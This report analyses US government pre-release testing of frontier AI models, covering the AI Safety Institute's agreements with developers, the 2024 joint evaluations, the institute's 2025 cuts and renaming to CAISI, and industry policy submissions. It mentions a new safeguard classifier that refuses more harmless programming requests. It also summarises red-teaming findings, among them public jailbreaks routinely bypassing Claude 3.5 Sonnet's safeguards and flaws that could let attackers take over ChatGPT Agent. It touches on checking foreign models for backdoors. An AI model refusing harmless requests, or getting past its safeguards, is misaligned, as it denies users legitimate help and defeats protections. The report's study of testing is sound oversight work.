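In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering a bill, SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), it would have been the first in the country to require companies building large-scale models to test them for safety. Developers would also have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it and undergo outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce the law, in some circumstances before any harm had occurred.

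Several reports, including Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), connected the bill with the August agreements. The bill had not yet reached Newsom when NIST announced them. Varghese wrote that day that legislators were expected to vote as soon as that week.

If the companies wanted federal testing in place of state law, one would expect them to have opposed SB 1047 and presented the institute as the alternative. OpenAI came close to doing this. In an August 21 letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, it argued that frontier models needed federal regulation and that states would compete with Washington for "scarce talent and resources". It also mentioned its endorsement of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill in Congress to back the institute. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Collaborate with US AI Safety Institute for Safety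 Testing* (2024) dates that endorsement to the same week as Altman's offer. On August 29, in a post quoted by SC Media, Altman wrote of the new agreement, "For many reasons, we think it's important that this happens at the national level."

Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI's letter is mostly about who should regulate and whether companies would leave California, and barely covers what the protocols or audits would require.

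OpenAI's agreement looks more like the result of a lasting preference for federal over state oversight than a tactic against SB 1047. OpenAI did not mention early access in its letter to Wiener, although Altman had announced the plan three weeks before and it would have been an obvious example of a federal alternative. After Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI still let the institute test its o1 model before release. In 2026, OpenAI was still arguing that states should not be asked to conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts".

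Anthropic took a different position on SB 1047. Some weeks earlier it had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of its changes. In its letter to Newsom, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company said that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It still worried about the attorney general's powers and about how the state would supervise auditors. It accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security, but doubted that Congress would act in time, so it suggested that California could use the US institute's guidance in its own regulations. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic signed the agreement to keep states from regulating.

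Opposition to the bill did not lead other companies to sign agreements with the institute either. Google and Meta had both sent Wiener letters expressing concerns, according to ThePrint, but neither had an agreement.

### A say in how the institute would test

Nobody had a settled way to test a frontier model in 2024, and the institute was just starting to write one down. On July 26, days before Altman's offer, it published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models and gave the public 45 days to comment. Kelly told Allen that the institute's research, guidance and testing should inform one another. A developer that worked with the institute at this stage could influence testing methods that might later become standard.

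One would expect companies with this aim to come forward early and ask for joint research as well as an assessment of their products. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, and both agreements provide for research with the institute on how to evaluate models. Altman said the purpose of his offer was to advance the science of evaluation, and Kwon hoped that other countries would build on the result. Anthropic was more explicit, telling Newsom eight days before NIST's announcement that it expected the institute to give advice on national security risks "based on its collaboration with AI companies including Anthropic".

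Anthropic's objections to the original version of SB 1047 support the same conclusion. That version would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue prescriptive guidance backed by penalties even where no harm had occurred. Anthropic called this too rigid for such a young field and said AI companies were better placed than most to work out which practices reduce risk. The federal institute was much closer to what Anthropic wanted because it gave advice and had no power to punish.

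Biden's order gave both companies a further incentive. Developers above the threshold would have to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". By helping the institute develop its tests, OpenAI and Anthropic could influence what they would later have to report.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a say in how the US AI Safety Institute tested models, they didn't necessarily want easy tests. The institute could hardly have designed good tests without learning from people who had built frontier models. Companies could comment on its draft guidance or join its consortium without giving it an unreleased model, so OpenAI and Anthropic offered considerably more than they needed to if they only wanted a say. They probably also wanted the test results, or the credit for having been tested.

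The incentive from the reporting duty ended when President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which the Congressional Research Service dates to January 20, 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements anyway. A spokesperson confirmed in May 2026 that both were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

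## What a voluntary pre-release test involves and what it has found

NIST has announced its agreements with developers but has not published their terms, so outsiders know what happens in a test mainly from the participants. The US and UK institutes published two joint reports in late 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with both institutes in September 2025. These accounts cover which model versions testers get, the tasks they set and some of the fixes that followed. They contain little about deadlines and nothing about what happens when a developer disputes a finding.

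### How a test proceeds

In a signed memorandum, the developer agrees in general to share models. The two sides still have to agree on which model the institute will get and when, and the developer makes the final decision. It can wait until after launch to share the model, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Britain.

The developer also chooses which versions of the model to supply. In May 2026 NIST said developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies they sometimes do not. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version first, then refine it against progressively stronger safeguards. They could also use the unprotected version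 as a benchmark for judging how harmful a protected version's answers were.

Some developers give testers help that no real attacker could expect. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Such help lets a small team find weaknesses quickly, but some of them would be much harder for an outsider to find, so a count of them overstates the danger to the public.

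Both joint reports from 2024 describe "a limited period" of access without giving the number of days, and the institutes warned that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. OpenAI's later work with the UK institute on biological safeguards lasted for months, from May 2025 through two product launches that summer. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can be more valuable than a single evaluation before launch.

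In 2024 the institutes tested models with exam questions, practical tasks using software tools, and red-teaming. In red-teaming, specialists looked for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Another model usually graded the exam answers, and a person who knew the subject checked the grading. Scientists also watched the models work and judged what they could do.

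The institutes ran the same kinds of task on older models for comparison, because a score such as 40% is hard to interpret by itself. If a new model does no better than those already on sale, it probably adds little danger.

The US institute also borrows experts from other agencies. For the o1 test, the NSA and CISA helped with the cyber tasks, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institute convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that regularly gives feedback on evaluations. When testers work in classified settings, the public probably won't see their conclusion or the evidence for it.

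Finally, the testers report to the developer, which decides what to fix. In both 2024 tests, the institutes delivered their findings before the launch. Fixes can need testing too. In the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened its prototypes after each round of testing, and the UK institute attacked them again. None of the published accounts mentions a fault that would oblige a developer to delay a release.

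Publishing the results is a separate decision. In 2024, the public got a summary and a technical report for each model. The report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by US AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages and includes the instructions for the automated grader used in the safeguard tests. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models, so even the fullest public accounts were incomplete on one of the subjects that worry governments most.

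### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes published their results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, four weeks after its release, and for OpenAI's o1 on December 18, 13 days after its release. Those models are now two years old, and they often failed at hacking exercises for beginners. By June 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts". The two reports are still useful as examples of what a test can establish.

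NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covered safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

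| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

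For the machine-learning task, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

Most of the differences between the tested models and the comparison models are small. On the US cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 showed the clearest advance, solving 18 of the same 40, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Otherwise, the institutes found o1 largely on a par with models already available.

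The two reports give inconsistent scores for the same models. All four comparison models in December had also been tested in November. None scored above 36% on the UK's apprentice-level tasks in November, but the best scored 46% in December. On the machine-learning task, Sonnet scored 57% in November, but no comparison model, including Sonnet, scored above 49% in December. NIST's summaries don't explain these differences. The institutes may have changed the prompts and tools around the models or the way they averaged repeated attempts. Scores that move by ten points between two tests of the same model are a poor basis for a strict pass mark.

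The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests. The institutes may therefore have tested a weaker model than the one customers later used.

In biology, Sonnet performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and in most cases far below human experts. When the US institute gave it specialist biology software, its results improved and sometimes exceeded those of the experts. The same kind of software helped o1, especially with questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing either model without it would have underestimated what the model could do.

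The worst result concerned Sonnet's safeguards. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards on the version the US institute tested, and the UK institute found it could "routinely" get past Sonnet's safeguards too. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic launched the model after receiving these findings. That was defensible because the model could do little that existing ones could not, but it shows that a bad safeguard result did not by itself stop a release in 2024. NIST did not say whether Anthropic had changed anything in response.

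### What the companies said they had gained

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts of the following year on September 12, 2025. By then the institutes were doing more than scoring finished models, and both companies could name specific fixes.

The most concrete example in OpenAI's account is the test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but with further work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of their being reported.

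This is good evidence for government testing, but customers already had the product when it was tested. It also shows the risk of a short testing window. If the testers had run out of time after their first analysis, they would have reported two harmless bugs.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week, and the UK testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. By OpenAI's account, the UK institute believed the whole system had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, developing a broadly effective attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings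 that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement was due to the institute, because OpenAI also ran three campaigns with more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing and worked with other outside groups.

Anthropic described a similar exchange with both institutes over its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases. The institutes found several kinds of weakness, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that fault. Another was so recent that Anthropic was still making improvements based on it when it published the account.

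The institutes supported these accounts in general terms. UK AISI and NIST both welcomed the two posts and referred readers to them, and NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". But both left the details to the companies, which had an interest in choosing faults they had already fixed or were about to fix. In their posts, neither company gives an example of a recommendation it rejected or mentions postponing a launch.

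The 2025 accounts are strong evidence that government testers found real faults and that developers fixed some of them, but weaker evidence of how those developers would respond to a fault that was expensive to fix.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the new terms reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not describe individual changes. As in 2024, the stated purposes include voluntary product improvements. They also include giving the government a clear picture of international competition in AI, which has more to do with industrial policy than with the safety of a particular model.

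CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is far more than the public record suggests. The count is hard to interpret because the agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not separate them. It also did not name the models or say how many evaluations had led to a change.

Five developers had agreements by May 2026. Meta was the obvious exception, and in June the administration was pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. The next day, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta expected to join. It is unclear whether Meta or any other developer has signed since. Joining the White House's wider commitments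 that autumn did not commit companies to giving CAISSI their unreleased models.

The pressure on Meta also suggests that the arrangement had become less voluntary by the summer of 2026. A company could still decline, but it could expect a call from the White House if it did.

### Whether a test has changed a release

The companies' 2025 accounts show that tests have changed the safeguards around models. Launches that a developer postponed or restricted because of a government tester's findings are harder to find. The documents that developers publish with their models can confirm that a test took place. For instance, an October 2024 addendum to Anthropic's Claude 3 model card records that both institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before release, but that is not evidence that they influenced the launch. Three episodes from the summer of 2026 bear more directly on whether testing has affected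 a release.

In the strongest case, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before launching a restricted version on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). After the preview, the government asked the company to hold back the public release, Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI complied by first releasing the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it disclosed to the government, and said it would continue testing before a general release in the coming weeks.

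Here officials saw an unreleased model and made a request, and the developer changed its plans, but it is much less certain that a test was the reason. Gizmodo, citing Axios and an anonymous source, reported that the request followed a finding that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, meaning hacking skills comparable to those that had kept Anthropic from releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It is unclear from that account whether government testers or OpenAI's own staff made the finding. A preview can also consist of a demonstration and the company's own results. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's work persuaded the officials or they had already decided.

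OpenAI's chief executive wrote in a memo, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that this process was "not our preferred long-term model", and the company said publicly that such a process should not become the default. OpenAI had volunteered for early access in 2024, and that access now gave officials an opportunity to ask for a delay.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A finding made after launch prompted the controls, not a government test before release. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

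CAISI played a part in the return of Anthropic's models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company. CAISI's tests probably helped to reassure officials, although neither Anthropic's statement nor Lutnick's shows that they were decisive.

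The episode also supports a practical argument for including comparison models in tests. Anthropic said that several less capable models, both its own and other companies', could find the same software flaws that Fable found in the Amazon report. If that is right, a joint test like 2024's could have shown officials before the launch how little this bypass added. Anthropic's account does not make clear how much of Fable CAISI had tested by June 9. Afterwards the company promised government testers expanded early access to both models and safeguards, staff to work beside them and a "significant" amount of computing power. It limited early access to models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and it did not promise a minimum number of days.

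The best-documented delay of the summer resulted from a developer's own testing. In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model and said it would increase testing and security before any release, because its evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's internal safety rules required this, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

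In these accounts, government testers have repeatedly led developers to strengthen safeguards, sometimes before launch. The government has also restricted one launch after a preview and interrupted another model's sale after a private report. None of the accounts attributes a postponed launch to a specific finding by the US or UK institute. Such a case may well have gone unreported, because developers have little reason to announce that a model was not ready and the institutes keep much of their work confidential.

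### Results the public no longer sees

Days after the executive order of June 2, 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. In November the Associated Press, carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

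There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of a working attack would help criminals, and classified tests have to stay classified. But the companies' 2025 posts described flaws in general terms after the flaws were fixed, and the 2024 reports gave scores and comparisons without giving anyone the means to do harm. It is possible to keep methods secret and still disclose whether a model was tested, how long the testers had and what they advised.

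Without those reports, the public learns most of what it knows about the US institute's work on American models from developers. Anthropic's statement that CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong may be accurate, but CAISI has published no evaluation that outsiders could use to check it. Outsiders also cannot check the testers' work. Anyone could notice that the 2024 scores shifted between November and December because both sets were public. A similar inconsistency in a confidential report might mislead the officials who rely on it.

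The independence of the findings is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or tone down results to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money.

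The UK institute still publishes its findings, and those on Mythos 5 in 2026 were unflattering to the developer. Its reports can partly make up for the loss, but only for models it receives, and the American request in September 2026 interrupted its early access before being reversed soon after. There has been no public report since June 2026 of a US institute test delaying a launch, but this is weak evidence that none did.

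## How the companies responded to the 2025 cuts and renaming in the US

The US AI Safety Institute published its report on OpenAI's o1 a month before Donald Trump returned to office. The institute survived his repeal of the Biden order on January 20, 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but it was now part of an administration that had campaigned against the policy behind it. Over the next five months, it lost its director, nearly lost much of its staff, and was renamed.

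### Threatened cuts and actual ones

The US AI Safety Institute's director left in early February, according to Kowatek's *US AI Safety Institute could face big cuts*. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* later noted that the institute also had no part in that month's international AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

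On February 19 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Lawfare put the number at 497, all probationary employees, which usually means those in their first year or two on the job. Such a cut would have hit the institute especially hard, because it was new and most of its staff were probably recent hires. The Hill, citing Bloomberg, reported that managers had already told some NIST employees they would lose their jobs, but that officials had not yet decided how far the cuts would go. Fortune wrote that the institute was "effectively done for anyway".

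NIST then fired 73 probationary employees in the first week of March, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). That is about one in seven of the planned number. The figure covers the whole agency, and it is unclear how many of the 73 worked at the institute. Axios later wrote that the institute had "narrowly" avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit led by Elon Musk.

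The companies could not have known this in mid-March, when they sent the White House their advice on AI policy. Federal agencies had yet to submit their plans for further layoffs to the White House, and Platformer described the institute as "currently being gutted".

### What changed in June

The administration first considered a name that kept the word "safety". Two people told Axios that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen a draft press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on June 3, and the new name dropped "safety".

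Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" when he announced the institute's reform in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The complaint was odd because the institute had never regulated anyone.

FedScoop noted that the evaluations, voluntary agreements and security guidance all carried over. Most of the changes concerned the center's dealings with other countries. Allied institutes do not appear in the new list of duties, although the joint tests with Britain had taken place only months earlier. CAISI was to resist foreign regulation, track how widely people use foreign AI systems, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

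### Anthropic's request to keep the institute

By then the developers had told the administration what they wanted. Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan on January 23, and on February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go in it. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, has 10,068 responses on its website. The deadline was March 15, about a week after the dismissals at NIST, so the consultation was an obvious place for a company to argue for saving the institute.

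In its submission of March 6, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce" and build on the agreements the institute had signed with developers. It also wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the defence and intelligence agencies. To run those tests, it wanted the government to have classified computing facilities and a team that understood both AI and national security.

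Anthropic had found in its own tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was better than earlier models at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this. Anthropic expected many other companies' models to develop similar capabilities, and argued that the US government needed to be able to check them quickly. It added that testing for such risks might one day have to be compulsory, but that the government first needed the means to gather evidence on whether it should be.

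Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was one of the institute's two partners. But it named the institute, which the administration seemed ready to close, when it could have asked for government testing in general, as others did.

### OpenAI's offer of a trade

OpenAI (2025) also named the institute in a submission dated March 13, which proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would oversee the framework, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and would work with the White House official in charge of AI policy. Companies would get "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the government instead of dealing with each agency separately.

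Under the proposal, developers could choose to share what they knew about risks and new capabilities and could test models at secure federal sites. The government would coordinate technical standards and give developers classified intelligence about threats. It would protect confidential information they shared and make it easier for them to win government contracts, including for national security work.

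OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws, and put the whole proposal under the heading "Preemption". It counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies in the partnership would get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a regulation was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, so the protection was mainly against similar future bills. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

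In 2024, OpenAI already preferred federal to state oversight, but it offered early access without publicly asking for anything in return. It now described that access as part of an exchange.

There is a reasonable case for a trade like this, because protection from fifty sets of state rules would have given companies without an agreement a strong reason to join. But the exchange was unequal. The protection would have had the force of law, while participation would have been "purely voluntary and optional", and OpenAI did not propose a minimum requirement for participants. A developer might have been freed from state safety rules after giving testers a few days with a finished model. The institute would also have gained no powers to replace those the states lost.

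### Google's silence on the name

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent on the same day as OpenAI's submission, Google never mentioned the AI Safety Institute but asked for much of the work the institute did. Google thought it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where the government had unique expertise, such as national security, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST create voluntary tests for major risks, write guidelines on security and responsible scaling (tightening safeguards as models become more capable), research ways to make models harder to tamper with, and help private evaluators get started.

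Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It listed this as a separate request and did not offer testing in return.

Google's most distinctive idea was "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on narrow, rigorous assessments and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. Google summed this up as "test once, run everywhere". The idea resembles Meta's 2024 objection that an American company should answer only to American rules, but it is more constructive because it would give foreign governments something in exchange. It would also have reduced the UK institute's role.

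The scheme depends on an American tester whose work other governments trust. Google therefore had a practical reason to want the institute's work to continue, even if the company did not care which office did it.

### Microsoft and Meta

The positions of Microsoft and Meta are harder to establish. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises both submissions without mentioning the institute. According to that summary, Microsoft's priorities were electricity and computing power, access to public data, training for workers, the use of AI in defence and cybersecurity, and laws against deepfake fraud. Meta's were freedom to publish open-weight models, government use of those models, a ruling that training on public data is fair use, and fewer conflicting state laws.

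The PYMNTS summaries are only a few points long. The one of Anthropic's submission leaves out the institute, even though the submission explicitly asks for it to be preserved, so the institute's absence from the other two summaries is weak evidence that those submissions didn't mention it.

The evidence on Meta is somewhat better. Platformer received the submission from the company and reported that most of it argues for open models and that it never uses the word "safety". If so, Meta cannot have written out the name "AI Safety Institute". But Platformer's count is not fully reliable, since it found the word only once in OpenAI's submission, which uses it at least three times. Meta may also have referred to NIST or to government testing in other words.

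Meta had a reason to avoid the subject of government testing. It worried that the administration would restrict the export of open models, and warned that restrictions would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Praising a government body that looks for dangerous capabilities before release would have been awkward alongside that argument.

### What the companies signed together

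Microsoft and Meta did support government testing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose other members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its response of March 14, the forum said that companies' own national security tests benefit from "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It called NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories well placed to improve the science of testing, and asked for new test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

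The Forum named the British institute but not the American one. It advised Washington to coordinate more closely with "the U.K. AI Security Institute (AISI) and related bodies" and with "foreign AISIs", a phrase that implies there is also a domestic one. The omission was probably deliberate, since two of the Forum's six members had agreements with the US institute. The members probably all agreed that the government should test models but did not want to defend a body whose name the administration disliked. The Forum's response does not show which members, if any, wanted to go further.

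A letter to Lutnick four days earlier was similar. The signatories of *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) were:

- the Software & Information Industry Association
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)
- the Center for AI Policy
- the Computer & Communications Industry Association
- Engine
- the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF
- the Internet Infrastructure Coalition
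- TechNet

The signatories were trade associations and advocacy and research groups, and no developer signed in its own name. They warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would damage American leadership in AI. They credited the first Trump administration with starting NIST's work on AI, praised its "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". They did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

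Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, had been more direct when it wrote without the trade associations. According to Axios, it had written the week before to Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supporting the institute by name. Companies had also been more direct before Trump's return. In October 2024, Amazon and Anthropic were among those that signed a letter to Congress from ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) supporting a basis in law for the institute's work.

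### Defence, adaptation or silence

Some of the companies appear to have defended the institute or adapted to the new administration, often both, and some appear to have fallen silent.

Anthropic was the institute's clearest defender. It asked for the institute by name in March, and in May it joined a request to Congress for more money for NIST's work on AI. But it also adapted its language, opening its submission with support for "America's dominance and leadership" in AI and presenting testing as a matter of national security throughout. Platformer compared this to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. The comparison is fair about the tone, but the argument was not new, since biological weapons and cyberattacks had already been among Anthropic's main concerns in 2024.

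OpenAI adapted to the administration's changes more than it defended the institute. It wanted a federal partner and was willing for the institute to become one, but its proposal would have worked just as well if the administration had closed the institute and opened another office. Google defended the institute's work but not the institute itself. It also adopted the administration's complaint about the previous administration, writing that AI policy "has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Neither company asked the administration to close the institute, nor did Anthropic.

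Microsoft and Meta said the least about the cuts and renaming, although they supported voluntary government testing as members of the Forum. Microsoft was much more supportive in May 2026, when it signed agreements with CAISI and the UK institute. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), its statement on the agreements, called "ongoing, rigorous testing" essential to building trust in advanced AI. By then, the White House had stopped viewing such tests with suspicion as a legacy of the Biden years.

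The Platformer and PYMNTS reports on the submissions do not cover xAI. Its position would have been unusual in any case, because its founder, Musk, was leading the unit that threatened the institute's staff with cuts.

Some companies avoided the institute's name, which may have been good tactics as well as caution. An official who wanted to drop "AI safety" could more easily keep a team of security testers if nobody made him defend the old name, and something close to this happened in June. There is no evidence, though, that the letters or submissions caused it. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* on the day of the change or soon after, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the survival of the institute's "core mission" reflected support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Carson was not a neutral judge, because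 he had organised some of that support.

After the renaming, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give the center access to their models and safeguards. This is better evidence of their attitude than a press statement would be, because giving access takes staff time and carries some risk.

### What the Action Plan gave CAISI

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI leads evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It also examines adversaries' AI systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. The plan makes recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for several agencies, including CAISI.

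Anthropic got most of what it had asked for on testing. The institute continued under another name, the agreements stayed in force, and the security agencies took part in the work. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on "strengthening safety testing and security coordination" and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission. That remark covers energy and government use of AI as well as testing. Anthropic still wanted stricter export controls and rules requiring developers to disclose more about their models.

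The wording of OpenAI's proposal matches CAISI's new role even more closely. OpenAI had asked for a "front door", and in June the Commerce Department made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact". OpenAI had also suggested checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the department assigned CAISI to look for "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence". Both texts include comparisons of American and foreign AI. The officials who wrote CAISI's list of tasks may have borrowed from OpenAI, or they may equally have used phrases that were common in Washington that spring. FedScoop treated the contact role as inherited from the old institute.

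But the plan did not preempt state laws, which was the other half of OpenAI's proposed trade. It recommends keeping federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, though the White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". OpenAI kept sharing its models with CAISI, so it evidently wanted relief from state laws but did not make that a condition of cooperating. That October, OpenAI (2025) told the same White House office it was "pleased" with the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy.

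Google did well on its requests about domestic testing capacity, since the plan kept testing voluntary and inside the Commerce Department. Google also wanted one government's test to satisfy all the others, but that required foreign governments to agree, which no American plan could ensure. The nearest equivalent was CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation, which involves negotiating more than testing.

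The plan did not give CAISI its own budget or legal basis. Congress controlled both, and Carson had already said in June that lawmakers now had to make sure the center had "sufficient resources and authority".

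## Requests that Congress fund the US institute and write it into law

Several developers had been asking Congress since 2024 to give the US institute a secure budget and a legal basis, which the Action Plan could not provide.

### What Congress can provide

A founding statute creates a public body and sets its duties. An authorisation of appropriations sets how much money Congress may later give the body, but it provides none. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year.

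Congress can fund the institute or write it into law without doing both. For fiscal year 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Roll Call, although CAISI had no founding statute. That sum is a maximum, so CAISI could receive less. People in Washington use "authorise" loosely to mean "establish by statute", so a request to authorise the institute is usually a request for a legal basis.

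If no statute establishes a government body, the official who set it up, or a successor, can close it without asking Congress. This danger was immediate in late 2024 because the institute had grown out of an executive order that Trump had promised to repeal, as NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported. If a statute says that the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" a center, closing it requires another act of Congress. Even then, an administration can leave its posts empty, and Congress can stop funding it.

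### The campaign of 2024

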